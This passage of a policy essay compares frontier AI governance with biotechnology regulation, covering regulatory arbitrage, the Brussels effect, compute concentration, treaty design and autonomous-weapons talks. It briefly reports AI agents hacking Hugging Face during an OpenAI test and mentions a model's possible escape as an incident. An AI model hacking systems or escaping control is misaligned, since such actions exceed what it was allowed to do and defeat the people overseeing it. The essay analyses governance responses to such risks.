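In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt examined English-language posts on Twitter that mentioned CRISPR in the weeks before and after the news. The posts' average positivity score fell from 0.61 to 0.50, and it fell in every country with more than 10,000 such posts. The reaction crossed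 borders, although people who post about CRISPR are hardly typical of the public.

He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in China, so he was not an obvious case of arbitrage. Official guidelines already opposed implanting edited human embryos, but the law was permissive and set no specific penalty for it. The scandal over his work led China to make it a crime in 2021, which brought the country's rules closer to Europe's.

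Such scandals might be more common in countries with loose rules. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt looked for signs of this in retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of error or misconduct. Countries with looser rules had more retracted papers on gene editing (a correlation of −0.39 between strictness and retractions), but some of those countries also publish far more papers. The correlation between strictness and the share of papers retracted was weaker, at −0.28, and could easily be due to chance.

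Several start-ups now openly want to create gene-edited babies, which He Jiankui did in secret. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a small company in San Francisco, was pursuing the birth of a genetically engineered baby with money from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates because American law prevents regulators from reviewing applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, was interested in Honduras.

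These were plans, and Preventive said it would first study whether editing could be made safe. But the conditions for arbitrage are all present, since investors see a large market, some countries have few rules, and a clinic needs only a small laboratory. One entrepreneur told the writer Walter Isaacson that clinics need not be in the United States, because people who could afford an edited baby would travel. People already travel for ordinary fertility treatment, which suggests that this is right.

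National law can instead bring a contested procedure under supervision. In *Innovation and Equity in an Age of Gene Editing*, Thompson, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) noted that Britain had voted to let clinics apply to use mitochondrial donation, despite a consensus in the EU against genetic changes that children can inherit. The technique uses part of a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain diseases. British families can ask for licensed treatment at home, so they have less reason to look for unregulated treatment abroad.

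### AI companies delay more than they leave

AI meets the first condition, high returns, and its rules differ between countries, but relocating does not always let a developer escape them. Germany's embryo law applies where a scientist does the work, so moving abroad helps the scientist avoid it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still be subject to the Act unless it also gave up its European customers.

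Companies have more often kept a product out of Europe than moved themselves. The table separates what they did from what they only threatened.

| Company | What happened | Type | Main rules involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March–April 2023 | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the privacy regulator | Withdrawal | Privacy |
| Google, May–July 2023 | Launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months after its wider release | Delay | Privacy |
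| Apple, 2024–25 | Brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones | Delay | Competition |
| Meta, from 2024 | Did not license some models that can interpret images to users in the EU | Withheld product | Privacy |
| Manus, 2025 | Moved its headquarters from China to Singapore | Relocation | Investment and technology controls |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Said it might leave the EU, then said within days that it had no plans to | Threat | AI Act |

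Only the threat was mainly about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The delays and withdrawals came from privacy and competition law. European privacy law reflects a moral view, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. But Europeans adopted that view long before chatbots existed, and it is weak evidence of whether they find AI itself objectionable. Apple was also in a wider competition dispute with the EU, so it had a reason to blame European rules for the delay.

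Manus, a start-up that makes software agents, is the clearest example of relocation in the table. Security competition explains its move to Singapore better than ethics does, because being based there made it easier to deal with American investors and suppliers when the US government was restricting investment in Chinese AI.

Threats to leave can influence law even if nobody leaves. OpenAI warned that California's 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. After he signed the milder SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Such threats are easy to make and hard for legislators to test. The record so far is a reason to discount them when a company has taken no concrete step to move, such as leasing offices elsewhere.

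### Downloads and remote access

Users can often get around AI rules more easily than companies can. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the work of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools that hide a person's location online. Like fertility patients who travel abroad for treatment, these users avoided a national restriction, but doing so took them only a few minutes and cost little or nothing.

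Downloadable models are harder still to keep out. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model on suitable computers. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the weights of its models remained available. This hardly matters for privacy, because someone who runs a copy on their own computer sends no data to China.

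Regulatory arbitrage matters much more for rules about dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a strict country could not recall the copies already in circulation. Its protection would depend on the rules of the most permissive country with a developer able to make such a model. The concentration of advanced chips limits how many countries could produce one, but people elsewhere could still use it.

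### The Brussels effect

The strictest large market may instead set the rules for everyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". If making a separate version for other markets is expensive, a company that follows EU rules to keep its European customers will follow them everywhere. Unlike arbitrage, this pushes companies towards stricter standards, and it doesn't require governments to agree.

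Whether a company applies EU rules outside Europe depends on whether it can cheaply treat Europeans differently. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended many of the law's rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead kept its users and employees where they were and moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish company to contracts under American law, so the new rules would not cover them.

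Safety testing is probably the hardest part of frontier AI development to separate by country. A developer trains and tests one model before selling it in many countries, so it gains little by doing the tests only for Europe. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet the AI Act's duties on safety, copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Most of the leading American developers therefore chose to follow the European code rather than leave the market.

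The signatures don't show how much the Act changed what the companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, and California now requires something similar. Stronger evidence would be a test or safeguard that a company adopted because of the Act and then applied to users outside Europe.

Other parts of an AI product are easy to vary by region. A company can show a label or a consent screen only to Europeans. It can also withhold the product from them for a while, as the delayed launches show. Whether it withholds the product depends on how much European sales are worth compared with the cost of complying.

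Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that the effect would be especially likely among large American technology companies with systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction was right.

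## What this evidence suggests for agreements on frontier AI

By December 2026, governments and companies had proposed several agreements on frontier AI, but none would yet stop a company from training or releasing a model. Experience with biotechnology suggests that moral disagreement could easily block a broad treaty that needs everyone's consent. Such disagreement is probably a minor obstacle to a narrow deal on testing or computing power among the few countries that build frontier models, where military rivalry is the bigger problem.

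### What is on the table

| Proposal | Who has joined | What it asks for | What it binds them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a way to discuss incidents | Talking, with no limits on models |
| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Nothing in writing |
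| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | A public promise without deadlines or common risk limits |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | No one yet | A global framework with independent oversight, within a year | Nothing |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | OpenAI's leaders | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Nothing |

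The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but the treaty lets members exempt national security and sets no limits on frontier models.

In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety and for human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026), but Voice of America reported that no written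 statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" requires real control or would include an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour and has little control over each decision.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so American companies can join an agreement that their government did not sign. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead.

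UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the framework he called for. Two days after his call, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution introduced by Russia that affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The objectors included the United States, the European Union and Japan. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections about procedure and the UN's proper role, and a US objection that the draft favoured particular technologies, but no moral or religious ones.

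OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a limit on AI's abilities and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the suggested metric is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty about the next word is roughly that of a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower scores mean better predictions.

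Perplexity would give companies a number to check, much as the 14-day rule on embryo research gave inspectors a date. However, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A laboratory would find it much harder to misrepresent an embryo's age.

### How AI differs from biotechnology

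In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that the best comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires scarce resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, the nuclear rules are a useful model. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to industry, as they did with the internet. Genetic engineering is the closest match if AI is dangerous but cheap to develop.

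Vermeer's account of genetic engineering supports keeping agreements narrow. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and many voluntarily paused the riskier experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. Five Soviet scientists took part and joined the consensus. The talks dealt mainly with technical questions, such as whether an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer.

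Scientists could not repeat this success with heritable changes to human embryos. After the birth of the gene-edited twins in China, some called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, but other leading scientists thought it unnecessary and unhelpful. Vermeer attributes the disagreement partly to ethics, which he also blames for the failure of the cloning talks. Larger commercial interests and the many more people who had a stake in the outcome by then may also have contributed.

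AI differs from biotechnology in its military value. Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as not dual-use, meaning that it does not have both civilian and military uses, but he does so by treating biological weapons separately. Still, no government thought that GM maize or cloned embryos would decide a war, and many governments now think that AI might. Drones have already made tanks largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine, according to a New York Times report cited in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Rivalry will therefore probably obstruct agreements on AI more than the history of biotechnology suggests.

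AI has also developed faster than embryo research did. Britain's 14-day rule was law for 26 years before scientists could grow a human embryo for almost 14 days, while ChatGPT appeared before the EU had finished writing its AI Act. A treaty that names particular techniques could be out of date before countries ratify it. One that sets up a body to revise the tests might last longer, but governments would have to trust that body with decisions they couldn't foresee.

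Vermeer wrote in 2024 that experts agreed less about the risks of AI than about those of genetic engineering, and that a pause was unlikely to succeed without more agreement. He thought a serious incident might change that. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a test run by OpenAI. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. But that same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. The incident may have helped to bring about declarations, but it did not lead to a pause.

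### Where the computing power is

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips in very large data centres. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing performance in their sample was in the United States and 15% was in China. They estimated that the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the shares are rough.

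China's largest AI data centres are still much smaller than those in the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

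A limit on the largest training runs might need agreement from only the United States, China and a few chip suppliers. Inspectors could find the training sites fairly easily, because each site uses as much electricity as a city. A ban on human cloning would be harder to enforce, because cloning a baby would require only a small laboratory, which could be in any country.

Controlling chips doesn't control finished models, though. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Vermeer warns that governments struggled to stop the spread of encryption software, which was just as easy to copy. A computing limit that left out downloadable models might therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

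### How many governments have to agree

A domestic moral veto might come from a church campaign or from a religious party that threatens to leave the government. If an agreement needs the consent of *n* countries, and each independently has a 95% chance of having no such veto, the chance that none of them has one is 0.95^*n*.

| Countries that must agree | Chance that none has a moral veto |
|---|---|
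| 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 128 | 0.001 |
| 190 | 0.00006 |

Suppose each country independently had a 95% chance of having no cultural or religious reason to veto an agreement. That number is invented, but it illustrates the risk of requiring consensus. An agreement between two countries would usually survive, while one that required the consent of 190 would almost certainly fail. For 190 countries to have an even chance of agreeing, the 95% would have to rise to 99.6%. These figures ignore every other reason to refuse, such as cost or military advantage.

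It is unrealistic, however, to assume that countries decide independently. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, it would be close to impossible for the Chemical Weapons Convention to have 193 members. Allies often vote together, and the Catholic Church teaches the same doctrine in every country. Governments also tend to object to the same kinds of treaty. Many have a moral reason to oppose a treaty on embryos, for example, while few have one to defend nerve gas.

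Suppose instead that four out of five draft treaties offend no country, while the fifth gives each country a 25% chance of a moral veto. Each country's overall chance of a veto is still 5% (0.2 × 0.25), but the chance that all 190 agree rises to about 80%, because the inoffensive drafts always pass and the offensive one almost never does. In this model, the choice of subject matters far more than the number of countries.

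Most treaties don't need every country's consent, so countries that object can stay out while the others go ahead. For frontier AI, this works only if the countries that stay out can't build frontier models, which gives the United States and China a practical veto under any voting rule. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. If every senator votes, 34 can block it, for moral or other reasons.

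### Which clauses would invite a moral veto

The cloning talks suggest that negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI should separate the clauses that governments can bargain over from those that some people regard as matters of principle.

| Clause | Moral content | Likely dispute | How to limit linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Low | Trade secrets and who runs the tests | Agree on the tests but let each country decide what to allow |
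| Reporting incidents | Low | Embarrassment and military secrets | List the kinds of incident and leave out offensive content |
| Computing limits | Low | Who loses an advantage, and how to detect cheating | Set a number without ruling on whether advanced AI is wrong |
| AI personhood | High | Whether a machine could have rights | Leave it to national law |
| Permitted speech | High | Political and religious expression | Keep it out of safety tests |
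| Surveillance | High | Privacy against state security | Negotiate separately |
| Ban on superintelligence | High | Whether humans should ever build it | Begin with a temporary, measurable limit |

The definitions in a treaty can add moral content to a clause that otherwise has little. China already checks whether chatbots' output conforms to "core socialist values". If a treaty required countries to test models for "harmful content", China could include criticism of its government in that category, and American courts might refuse to enforce the result. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would avoid that dispute. Codex, the food standards body, took a similar approach when it agreed on how to test GM food but left approval to each country.

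Adding a clause against AI personhood would make an agreement on testing depend on whether machines could ever have moral status. Countries might accept the clause now, because governments don't currently treat AI systems as legal persons and Pope Leo opposes the idea. But opinion on moral status may change, and countries could later want to leave the agreement for reasons that have nothing to do with testing.

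People can have moral reasons to support or oppose a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some supporters think that giving up human control is wrong whatever the benefits, while an opponent might think it wrong to forgo cures for diseases. The word is also a problem, because in September Trump ordered American agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). Under that usage, a treaty banning superintelligence would seem to ban ordinary AI too, including spam filters.

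A temporary limit on computing power could appeal both to people who want a permanent ban and to people who only want more time for safety research. The limit could fail in the same way as the narrow cloning treaty if supporters of a permanent ban would rather have no agreement than one that seems to approve everything below the limit. Aguirre's proposals include licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. He asks each country to enact these measures at home, so a government that disliked one could still adopt another, an advantage that would be lost if a single treaty combined them all.

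Linking issues in a negotiation can also help when each side wants something the other can offer. The United States might relax some controls on chip exports if China accepted inspections of its data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls fragmented AI rules the new normal, but it applies this claim to how countries adopt AI and treats chips and data centres separately. Countries could therefore keep different rules on chatbots and still agree to limit the largest training runs.

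### Autonomous weapons as a test

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without human intervention. They are a good test of whether moral agreement leads to a treaty, because governments have discussed them for 13 years and many people find them plainly wrong.

On 30 October Pope Leo urged governments to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". UN Secretary-General Guterres and the head of the Red Cross had made a similar appeal in August without using a religious argument, describing the targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line".

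Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so something other than the lack of a definition stopped them in November. Support for going further had also grown, from 42 countries in September 2025, when Brazil said on their behalf that an earlier draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

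The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters by midweek, though JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes some of them only as open to the idea. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

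The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that negotiators had avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The negotiators will decide later whether the instrument should be binding. The agreement, which the Swiss chair called a significant step forward, commits governments only to two more years of talks, and any of them can still block the outcome.

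The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, so its votes show more clearly which countries object. The resolutions in the table encouraged further work on the subject but did not ban anything.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
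| 2024 | 166 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | In eastern Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine. Elsewhere: China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye |
| 2025 | 164 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

Religion explains these votes poorly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the 13 countries that voted no or abstained in 2025. They include Catholic, Orthodox, Jewish, Sunni and Shia societies as well as officially atheist China. Argentina and Poland abstained although the Holy See wants a ban. Six of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva are historically Catholic. But Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear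 weapons, so their long interest in disarmament may explain their position better than Catholicism does.

Some countries also changed their votes too quickly for religion to be the reason. The United States voted yes in 2024, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It voted no a year later, after Trump had taken office. Six eastern European countries with Lutheran, Catholic and Orthodox traditions abstained in 2024. They share a fear of Russia. By 2025, only Poland of the six still abstained.

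Military interest fits the votes better. The opponents and abstainers in 2025 included the world's three largest military spenders, the United States, China and Russia. Human Rights Watch (2024) named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as countries that had declined to support the 2023 resolution while investing heavily in military AI. But the fit isn't perfect, because Britain has advanced armed forces and voted yes in 2024, though the resolution was so mild that doing so had little downside. Burundi voted no in 2025 and is not a leader in military AI.

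Another vote that year distinguishes countries' principles from their interests more clearly. The General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to call for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although they had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently didn't want the UN to direct how they run their arsenals, even when the resolution repeated their own policy.

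Still, the dispute over autonomous weapons is partly moral. American officials have argued that such weapons could hit targets more accurately and spare civilians, and someone might sincerely support them for that reason. But the US government changed its vote between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that moral conviction was not deciding its position.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus forum, as countries did to ban cluster bombs in 2008. More than 100 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to sell. This approach would work less well for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the computing power.

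### Shared fear and rivalry

Moral feeling could also help governments agree. Fear of losing control of AI is common across religions and regions. A pope, a secular UN official and the leader of the Chinese Communist Party have all called for human control of AI in similar words. Most people in nearly every country surveyed want AI regulated, so a government that signed an agreement might face little domestic opposition and could even gain votes.

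History gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about religion, property and political freedom, but both feared nuclear war. They set up an emergency hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that summer. The American and Chinese incident channel could work on a similar basis, since both governments would want to know whether a model's escape or a cyberattack was an accident.

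But fear can encourage an arms race, and in Jungherr and colleagues' survey it was associated with support for military AI. Countries have even left treaties that they once supported for moral reasons. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Finland then helped lead the declaration on keeping AI under human control. Finland's government may care about civilians as much as before, but it now has a stronger reason to want the mines.

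Moral agreement doesn't ensure that countries will comply, either. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An agreement on frontier AI would need inspections, which would make it harder to negotiate. The United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into data centres that may also serve their militaries.

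Rivalry over chips makes an agreement between the United States and China harder still. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) listed new American restrictions among the threats to the two countries' improved relations. An equal limit on computing power would constrain the United States first, because it has more of it, while a limit on chip exports would constrain China. Each government therefore has a reason to prefer the limit that restrains the other, even if both believe that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster.
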